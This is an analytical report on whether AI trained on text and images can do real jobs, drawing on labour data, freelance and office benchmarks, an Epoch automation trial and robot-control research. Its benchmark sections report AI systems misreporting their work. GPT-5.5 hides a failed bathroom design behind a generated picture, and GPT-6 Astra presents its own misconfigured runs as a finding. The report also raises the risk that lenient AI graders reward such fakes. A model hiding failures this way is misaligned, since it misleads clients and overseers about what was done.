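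Progress in AI may therefore look more general than it is. METR points out that developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade automatically, and Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. So models are trained most on the kinds of work that researchers can test most easily. METR adds that some hard-to-check jobs would be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because nobody would catch the failures.

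### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Text should be worst at conveying hand skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Their only instruction was safety training and a lesson on using AI. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use only the internet.

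Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though this difference could have been due to chance. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying someone's hand movements is easier than following a description of them.

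This trial is weaker evidence about hand skill than it first appears. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI models also often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing DNA sequences, which has nothing to do with hand skill. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

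However, the internet group also provides some evidence that text and video can convey hand skills. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group taught themselves from websites and videos, with a lot of practice.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

If AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job, it should affect new graduates first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for this pattern in payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In a revision with data up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put this relative decline at 19%, which doesn't mean that 19% of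 these young people lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge first, because it trains on it, and is less able to replace "the idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". Young workers have plenty of codified knowledge but little experience. The declines also appeared where people mostly use AI to automate work, but not where they mostly use it to help someone do the work.

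Other explanations don't involve AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, but this wouldn't account for a firm that responded to hard times mainly by hiring fewer junior programmers. A tax change in 2022 also made software development more expensive for American companies. But Congress reversed most of it in July 2025 and the gap has kept widening since, so the tax change is a poor explanation for the recent widening.

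Even if AI is the cause, the kind of knowledge young people have may not be the reason. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is usually easier than dismissing someone, so a firm that needs fewer people will often start by hiring fewer graduates, whatever its experienced staff know.

The support study also fits poorly with the explanation based on codified knowledge, because the AI in that study picked up experienced workers' tips and tricks and passed them on to novices. Perhaps experienced workers are protected because nobody has recorded most of their decisions together with the results. If so, that protection could disappear as employers record more. The Brookings commentary on tacit knowledge raises a longer-term problem, that delegating hands-on practice to AI could deprive people of the experience that builds know-how. A firm that hires no juniors for ten years may end up without the experts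 or a record of what they knew.

### Giving an AI a new employee's first year

The most direct test would be to treat an AI system as a new employee. Several firms could each give one copy of the system all their files. A second copy would have the files and could also attend meetings and ask colleagues questions. A third could do all this and also learn from the results of its own work. Every month, experienced staff would compare each copy's work with that of human recruits, without knowing who had produced it.

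If the copy with only the files kept up with the recruits, the records would have contained enough. If only the copies that could ask questions kept up, people could state most of the missing knowledge when asked. If only the third copy kept up, it would have learned from experience what it couldn't learn from the records. And if all three fell further behind the recruits during the year, despite getting the same answers and seeing the same results, that would be the best evidence so far that people in offices learn something from each other that machines can't yet pick up.

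Researchers could also use the payroll data, ranking exposed occupations by how thoroughly employers record experts' decisions and the results. If recording is what matters, employment of experienced workers should fall in customer support well before it falls in jobs done mostly through telephone calls and private conversations. If experienced workers stay equally safe in both, the explanation based on codified knowledge would look weaker, and the ease of not hiring people would look like a better explanation.

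## How well AI does work that is wholly digital

Mathematical work requires very little explanation from a colleague, because the problem and the answer are text, and the definitions and earlier results are in print. If text and images are enough for any cognitive work, they should be enough for mathematics, and soon afterwards for other jobs whose inputs and outputs are files.

Text and images capture enough of mathematics for AI to solve open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long a computer needs to solve certain logic problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI. Nobody had written these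 answers down before, so models can find answers that are missing from the material they learned from.

But mathematics also has a cheap way to tell right from wrong. The day after OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof, it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

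$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, then 500 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, which the checker picks out. A client who receives one piece of work from the same system, with no checker, has a 1% chance of getting good work. The proofs show that text is enough for some extremely hard thinking, but they are poor evidence of how often a model gets an ordinary job right.

### 240 jobs that freelancers had already done

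The best evidence on ordinary commissions is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It collects 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly through the freelancing site Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished work. One client wanted animations of new earbuds, and another wanted a browser game in which falling objects merge. The projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though half cost $200 or less.

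Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. It has risen quickly:

| When | Best model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
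| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

The latest figure comes from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, which ranks GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83%, one project behind the leader. Fable 5.1 is third at 17.92%. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%, based on only the 218 projects judges had seen when the US government restricted access to the model. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

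The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but because nearly every project fails, two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Two other checks are more reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every piece of AI work that the judges had accepted, and they re-examined a random sample from 50 projects without finding a wrongful rejection. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, so the true pass rate at launch could have been as high as about 8%.

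Some of the increase since then is due to better working conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, that the first agents had a one-hour limit and computers with little of the relevant software installed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised its work. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already been given more time and software than the first agents, and it scored only about 4%. So most of the improvement probably comes from the newer models.

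The latest score, 21%, covers only some kinds of remote work, so it isn't the share of all remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which lowers the score. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which may well raise it. The instructions also told the agents not to ask any questions, but a freelancer with a vague client would need to ask some.

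### Why longer jobs are not harder

METR's measure of progress, the length of task at which a model fails half the time, assumes that jobs which take people longer are harder for AI. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the assumption amounts to something like

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and $\beta$ is how steeply its success falls as jobs get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall at all. The rate is flat or slightly higher for projects that took people longer, so $\beta$ is close to zero or negative, and no value of $h$ describes the model usefully.

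One reason is that people and machines spend their time on different things. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that multimedia work takes people so long because it has many fiddly details. The earbud animations took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments took 30. A program can write out thousands of such details in minutes. But the Center for AI Safety reports that models still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

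The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Freelancers reported times for about 200 of the projects. If you divide those into four groups by length, Fable 5 has roughly eight successes in each, so a difference of ten percentage points between two groups could easily be luck. The line also combines very different kinds of work. AI could do worse on longer projects within each kind, such as coding or drawing, and the line could still be flat if the long projects tend to be of kinds that AI does well.

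Still, it casts doubt on the simple forecast that AI will take over remote jobs in order of length, first those that take an hour, then a day, then a week. The kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes.

### A bathroom that existed only as a picture

One client asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it, so that the pictures match the model. GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, and used an image generator to make a good-looking picture.

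The image was fine as a picture, but the client wanted a picture of a room that somebody could build, and nothing guaranteed that the objects in this one would fit the measurements. GPT-5.5 failed to produce the design and supplied an image that hid this failure. Text could have expressed the design, because a 3D model is just a long list of coordinates and materials.

It also shows why AI is bad at marking this sort of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was supposed to open the files and inspect them as a client would. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with human judges. Then they tried it on two new ones:

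| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. Even if the judge accepted all 15 of those, it also accepted at least 28 that people had rejected, so roughly two thirds of its acceptances were wrong. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for comparing them, but a client couldn't rely on it to check a particular project.

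The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge having the same weakness as the workers. To catch the fake, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current agents do badly. This could also affect training, where developers already use AI graders for work that ordinary tests can't check. If a grader accepts attractive fakes, training will lead models to produce more of them.

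### Whether the trouble is sound, software or taste

Someone who thinks words and pictures are too narrow might blame these failures on modality, since so many of the projects involve sound, video or 3D objects. That is right about some of them. But an agent can also fail because it can't operate the software, or because it can't tell that its work is bad. The likeliest causes seem to be these:

| Project | What went wrong | Likeliest cause |
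|---|---|---|
| Transcribing music | Models still can't do it | Hearing |
| Playtesting a real-time game | Models still can't do it | Speed, since the game moves on between screenshots |
| Eight-minute video | It lasted eight seconds | Tools, and failing to check the length |
| Several views of one house | The house changed between views | Making separate pictures in place of one 3D model |
| Engagement ring | Fable 5 gave it crude, rounded prongs | Taste, or not looking closely |

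How hard audio work is for AI depends on the task. Even at launch, AI matched or beat professionals on several audio projects, such as separating a singer from the accompaniment and making sound effects for an old-fashioned video game. An agent can do these by running the right tool on a file, but to transcribe a song it has to hear which notes are in the recording. Producing speech also seems to be harder than understanding it. On AudioMultiChallenge, a test of spoken conversation, Scale Labs reports a best score of about 60 for text replies and about 48 for spoken replies.

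The real-time game is a different problem. The agents take a screenshot, click or type, then take another screenshot. Each screenshot may show everything a player needs to know, but it is out of date almost immediately. A faster model might play quite well with the same kinds of input.

Trouble operating software explains some failures, but perhaps fewer than it used to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its rate on the Remote Labor Index is less than a third of that. The two tests aren't equally hard, and filling in online forms is very different from modelling a ring in Blender, a 3D design program. The agents may also have worse tools than the people they compete with. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops the agents use, so the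 agents use GIMP and FreeCAD instead.

AI agents' poor judgment of their own work probably accounts for a large share of the rest. In roughly 400 evaluations at launch, judges marked 45.6% of the AI's work as poor quality, 35.7% as incomplete and 17.6% as containing corrupt or empty files, with some work in more than one category. A freelancer would notice an empty file by opening it before sending it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking or listening. The weakness in visual perception described earlier would make this worse. Adding an AI critic improved the results, but a critic whose visual perception is no better than the agent's will miss the same errors.

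Legal work is nearly all text. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, has a benchmark of real legal tasks. The data company Mercor reports on its *Harvey LAB* page that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.4% on this benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 4.1%. Their rates on the Remote Labor Index were similar, at 8.3% and 6.3%. Difficulty with sound or 3D can't explain the low scores on legal documents. Tests that demand finished work seem to have been hard for these models, whatever the files contained.

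Researchers could separate these causes on the projects they already have. They could have a model give written instructions to a person who knows Blender but adds no ideas. If clients would accept the result, operating the software was the obstacle. They could also have a person comment on the model's draft as an ordinary client would, such as "the prongs look cheap", and let the model try again. If that fixed most projects, the model had the skill to do the work but couldn't see what was wrong with it. Projects that still failed with both kinds of help would be the most likely to reflect a limit on what the model has learned.

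### The office version

Two other benchmarks cover work that is closer to what people do in offices. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including one to quote a price to a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen et al., 2026) gives AI agents tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. Agents have to find what they need among files that include duplicates and other clients' papers.

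| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Typical product | Video, 3D models, designs, sound | Office documents | Text |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People | People | An AI with a list of requirements |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
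| Latest score | 21.25% | See below | 82.4% |

The best score on APEX-Agents at launch was 24.0%. Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its *APEX newsletter* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The scoring is strict, because an agent must meet every requirement of a task on a single attempt, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. The scores aren't perfectly comparable over time, because Mercor (2026) revised the tasks and tools in September and stopped giving credit for noncommittal answers. The AI judge is less worrying here than on the bathroom task, because checking whether a memo contains a certain figure doesn't require software skills.

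For GDPval, 74% means that experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%. The ranking that Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* keeps up to date compares models only with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 1,866 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,830. By the usual formula for such ratings, a gap of $d$ points means that the stronger model wins with probability

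$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

so Opus 5.5 should win about 55% of the time. That gives no idea how either would do against a person.

High scores on GDPval's public tasks may also be inflated. Mercor wrote new tasks of the same kind and kept them private. Opus 5 fell from 85.6% on the public tasks to 62.9% on the new ones, and Grok 4.6 from 86.0% to 61.8%. Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five leading models, 78.6%, but the highest private one, 65.3%. Harder tasks could explain the lower scores but probably wouldn't change the ranking this much, so some of the other models may have learned something about the public tasks in training.

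AI has improved at both text and multimedia work since February, so the gap between its current scores on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can do text but not much else. On APEX-Agents, the success rate rose from 30% to about 82%, which multiplied the odds of success by 11. On the Remote Labor Index, it rose from about 4% to 21%, which multiplied the odds by 6. Both comparisons include changes to the tests or the agents' tools, so the exact factors don't mean much. AI started from a much lower level on multimedia work and has improved only somewhat more slowly.

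### Sixty-five per cent of a job at Epoch

Brand and Burnham warned in February 2026 that even a perfect score on all three benchmarks wouldn't show that AI could replace the people who do this work. Every task has one set of instructions and one delivery. The requirements never change partway through, and no task depends on remembering, for example, that the company promised a client something different last year. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also include exactly the files the worker needs. Brand and Burnham expected AI that scored highly to change jobs as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

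In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models had to gather the context themselves, and the results were judged by the standards Epoch's staff apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch counts this as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

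A partial-credit score can make a model seem much closer to doing a job than it is. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional tasks from 55 lines of business, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% with partial credit but completes only 45.9% of the tasks. Whether partly finished work is useful depends on how long it takes to fix. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements may be very useful to an editor if the gaps are easy to spot, but if the mistakes are hidden in a spreadsheet, it may be quicker to start again.

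One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes at Epoch was of the hidden kind. While running a trial experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Most researchers would have suspected the settings first. The work was entirely in text, so the mistake didn't come from misreading a picture or struggling with an awkward program.

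The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's charts to learn from but still produced one with too much information. But Epoch had already dropped a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

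Agents could get some of the missing information by asking questions. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice that they lack information and ask for it. The best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores about 80, and GPT-6 Astra scores about 65. These scores suggest that current models can often ask for what they need, which the Remote Labor Index forbids, but they would still need someone who knows the answer.

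### Where each side should expect the failures

People who think text and images are enough should expect scores on the Remote Labor Index to rise as scores on APEX-Agents have. On their view, 3D work and animation lag because developers have had fewer good examples to train on and no easy way to check the results. They should also expect the remaining failures to be spread fairly evenly across types of project, and better software and better critics to remove many of them without any new kind of training.

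LeCun's and Spiegel's views are consistent with almost any score on APEX-Agents, since contracts and spreadsheets are mostly symbols. They should expect agents to keep failing at projects that require imagining how real things fit together or move, such as whether a ring's prongs would hold the stone, even after agents can use Blender as well as a professional. It would count against LeCun's and Spiegel's views if models trained only on recorded data began to get nearly all of these projects right.

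If unwritten knowledge is the main obstacle, file type should hardly affect how well AI does the work. A model might reach 100% on all three benchmarks and still produce work that Epoch's staff had to redo, because the benchmarks supply information that a newcomer would have to find out. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the tidy briefs in the Remote Labor Index with the client's first message. Scores should then fall for both text and 3D projects, and recover when the model can ask the client questions.

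Fable 5.1's results don't fit any of these explanations neatly. Mercor gives it 68.6% on APEX-Agents, against 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. LeCun would predict a gap in that direction, but a shortage of training examples would also produce it. Its cluttered chart at Epoch looks more like a failure to learn Epoch's taste, although Epoch had supplied many pictures that showed it. A breakdown of the 51 freelance projects that Opus 5.5 completed would be more informative than another overall score. If hardly any of them required a sound 3D model, the perception argument would look much stronger.

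## Whether systems built on text and images can do physical work

Modelling a ring on a computer is hard for current AI, and roboticists have long expected picking up a real one to be harder. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

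Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and fleeing for hundreds of millions of years, so brains do these things very well and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to match them.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and tasks that are far too hard for both. Among the remaining tasks, those that are hard for people will tend to be easy for machines and vice versa, even if evolution has nothing to do with it. Face recognition also fits Moravec's explanation poorly, because it is a very old ability, yet machines could do it well long before they could do research mathematics.

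A simpler explanation is that people have written down their reasoning, including many proofs, but have rarely needed to describe exactly how to make a movement such as picking up a sock. If this is the main reason, robots should improve quickly once somebody records enough movements, even at skills that evolved long ago.

### How a picture becomes a movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a multimodal model that also produces movements. For example, Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes the first Gemini Robotics model as Gemini 2.0 with physical movement added as a new kind of output.

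RT-2, which Google DeepMind built in 2023, is one of the easiest to understand. It receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and replies with eight tokens. One says whether to stop, three say how far to move the hand in each direction, three say how to turn it, and one sets the gripper. To turn a movement $a$ into a token, the software divides the range from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ into 256 equal steps and finds the step number

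$$b = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} \right\rfloor.$$

If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.8 millimetres wide. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the model chooses again.

Google's researchers took a model already trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on demonstrations in which people steered robots by remote control. The demonstrations were collected with 13 robots over 17 months. The model learned from them by ordinary next-token prediction, with the person's movements as the tokens to predict. The researchers also kept web data in the training so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned earlier.

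Tokens are a clumsy way to describe fast, smooth motion. The π0 model, released by the startup Physical Intelligence in 2024, produces continuous commands instead, 50 at a time. It begins with random numbers and corrects them in ten small steps. If $A_\tau$ is the list of commands at stage $\tau$ and $o$ is what the robot currently observes, each step is

$$A_{\tau + 0.1} = A_\tau + 0.1\, v_\theta(A_\tau, o),$$

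where $v_\theta$ is the correction the model has learned to make. The random start is useful when there are several good ways to move. Suppose a robot can reach past a cup on the left or on the right. A model that averaged the demonstrations would knock the cup over, for the same reason that LeCun's pixel predictor shows two faint pens. With a random start, π0 can end up at either of the good movements.

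Many robots also have a second model for planning (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). In the system Google DeepMind (2025) described, the planning model sends the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step, so text can be the interface even between two parts of a robot. A different approach is to skip training on robot data and combine a general model's output with separate programs that work out how to grasp things and where to move (Zhang, *VLABench*, 2025).

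### What the web teaches a robot

The RT-2 paper tested how much earlier training on web data helped robots handle unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It compared versions of a model with 5 billion parameters. The version trained only on robot demonstrations succeeded 9% of the time. The version trained first on web data and then on robot demonstrations succeeded 42% of the time, or 44% when the robot training also included web data.

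The comparison with 9% is a little unfair, because a model that large needs more data than the demonstrations could provide. A better comparison is RT-1, a much smaller model that Google designed for those demonstrations and that had much less earlier training. RT-1 succeeded in 32% of tests in unfamiliar situations, and the largest RT-2 in about 62%, so learning from the web roughly doubled the success rate. It also let the robot follow instructions that no demonstration had covered, such as moving a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift.

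But the researchers also reported that web training didn't teach the robot any new movements. It could only apply the movements in the demonstrations to new objects and requests.

Physical Intelligence found something similar in 2025 with π0.5, a model for tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Leaving out the web data mainly hurt the robot's ability to find unfamiliar kinds of objects, but its tidying suffered more when demonstrations from other robots were left out.

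These experiments suggest that text and images are good for telling a robot what to move and where to put it, but much less useful for the movement itself. This roughly matches the results of the tests of blind people and of word ratings, in which language conveyed kinds of things well and movement badly.

### Brackets in a factory and laundry in a simulation

Google DeepMind released its latest vision-language-action model (VLA) in November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial in which humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers. They succeeded 96% of the time.

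This was a proof of concept, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. The number of trials matters because if the robots succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could easily be as low as 80%, whereas 960 out of 1,000 would put it very close to 96%. Even a true 96% may not be enough for a factory. If that rate applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 1,000 in a shift would get about 40 wrong, and workers or an inspection system would have to find them.

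A robot that sorts brackets all day has a much narrower job than one that helps around a house. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

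GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could also walk the robot to a goal. Those four tasks seem to account for 40 of Astra's successes, which would leave 21 successes in the other 60 episodes.

The failures are close to LeCun's complaint that AI can't clear the dinner table. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. But LeCun's claim that language models are "completely helpless" in the physical world is no longer true. Astra completed the conveyor task, which requires fitting shapes together, in all ten attempts, though only in simulation.

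Simulated contact can be simpler than real contact, so tests on real robots are also useful. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra controlling a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When Astra worked from camera images and chose the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time, even on the easier test. The list of movements therefore seems to have left out a lot of what Astra needed.

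However, these results depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could do real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. In the second case, much of the physical skill may come from the controller rather than the language model.

### Screwing in a light bulb

In July 2026, Google DeepMind published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of the model in the Mercedes trial. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists these results for a robot with humanlike hands:

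| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing or opening a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

On video, screwing in a light bulb looks almost the same as unscrewing one played backwards. But the thread already holds the bulb straight when you unscrew it, while screwing one in requires finding the start of the thread, which people do largely by feel. The gap in success rates doesn't prove that the robot needed touch, since it could also come from needing more precise aim. Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success rates by 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task. Even if the success rate for screwing in a bulb doubled, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

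Touch also tells you how hard to grip. To hold a glass of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures how much friction there is between finger and glass. For a 300-gram glass, that might be 2.5 newtons when the glass is dry ($\mu = 0.6$) and 7.4 newtons when it is wet ($\mu = 0.2$). A camera may not show whether the glass is wet, but fingers can feel it start to slip.

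These systems also have to respond quickly. A slipping glass falls at most $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$. People tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second, before the glass has fallen more than about 5 centimetres. The largest RT-2 model produced a movement command one to three times a second. Even at three times a second, the glass could fall 54 centimetres before the model received the next picture. π0 sends up to 50 commands a second, but it normally carries out about half a second of commands before using a new picture.

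Engineers can put a fast, simple controller underneath the slow model. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a small network from Nvidia and its collaborators that turns movement instructions into rapid motor signals. It was trained in simulation and worked on a real robot without further training. Such a controller solves much of the speed problem for walking, but it helps less with holding a wet glass unless the robot has sensors that detect slipping.

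Robotic surgery is the best argument that touch matters less than it seems. For more than twenty years, most surgical robots gave surgeons no sense of force, so they judged how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. Vision can therefore replace a lot of touch. But the surgeons already knew how tissue feels from handling it themselves, which may be why they could judge force by sight.

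### Why nobody has an internet of robot movements

People write emails and post photographs for their own reasons, and AI developers can collect them afterwards. Robot data has to be recorded on purpose, which requires buying a robot and usually having a person steer it. The video model V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video. An operator working 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to record that much robot data. π0, a robot control model, trained on about 10,000 hours.

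Robot data also doesn't transfer easily, because a movement that works for one robot's hand may be useless for another's. This problem seems to be getting smaller. Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its models can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. Companies are also finding cheaper ways to collect data. The startup Generalist reported in late 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects.

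Simulation is cheaper still, and it works well for walking because floors are easy to simulate. A damp towel is harder to simulate. Ordinary video of people is plentiful, but it doesn't record how hard they push.

Progress has been faster than some roboticists expected. Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he devised a set of household challenges in September 2025, such as hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots beat the test within months. But one filmed success doesn't show how often a robot would fail. Commercial trials are more informative, but they often use generous measures. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a cleaner's worked without human help 92% of the time, but this doesn't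 show how much of the work it did properly.

### How many hours the web is worth

Someone who thinks that training on text and images helps robots do physical work can point out that training on web data doubled RT-2's success in unfamiliar situations, and that Astra learned to fit parts together from five practice runs and its own notes. On this view, robots mainly need better hands, faster models and a modest amount of practice.

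But the same results also fit the view that text and images don't contain what robots still need to learn. RT-2 gained no new movements from the web, and the simulated humanoid did worst with dishes and laundry. Figure, a robot company, had already shown a humanoid loading a dishwasher in 2025 after training on demonstrations. So robots can load dishwashers, but they may have to learn how from recorded movement. This view seems more convincing for delicate work with the hands than for walking or sorting brackets.

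The most useful measurement would be success in unfamiliar homes per hour of robot data. Researchers could train two series of robots on increasing amounts of data, one series starting from a model that had learned from the web and the other starting from nothing. For each success rate $s$, they could then calculate

$$R(s) = \frac{\text{hours needed without web training}}{\text{hours needed with web training}}.$$

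If $R$ were 10 at a success rate of 50% and still about 10 at 95%, text and images would be helping with the hard parts of the job as well as the easy ones. If $R$ fell towards 1 as the success rate rose, the last part of the skill would have to come from robots, however much the web helped at the start. The researchers would also need to keep the number of training homes the same, because variety matters as well as hours. With about 100 homes in its training data, π0.5 did nearly as well in new homes as a version that had trained in the test homes.

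A cheaper test would be for Artificial Analysis to let volunteers drive its simulated humanoid using only the head camera and the commands available to the models. If people could load the dishwasher after a few practice runs, the images must contain enough information for the task, and the models are using them badly. If people failed too, the most likely causes would be the robot's hands, the controls or the missing sense of touch. Researchers could then add touch sensors and see whether people or models improved more.

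## How much paid work is done on a screen, and what automating it would do

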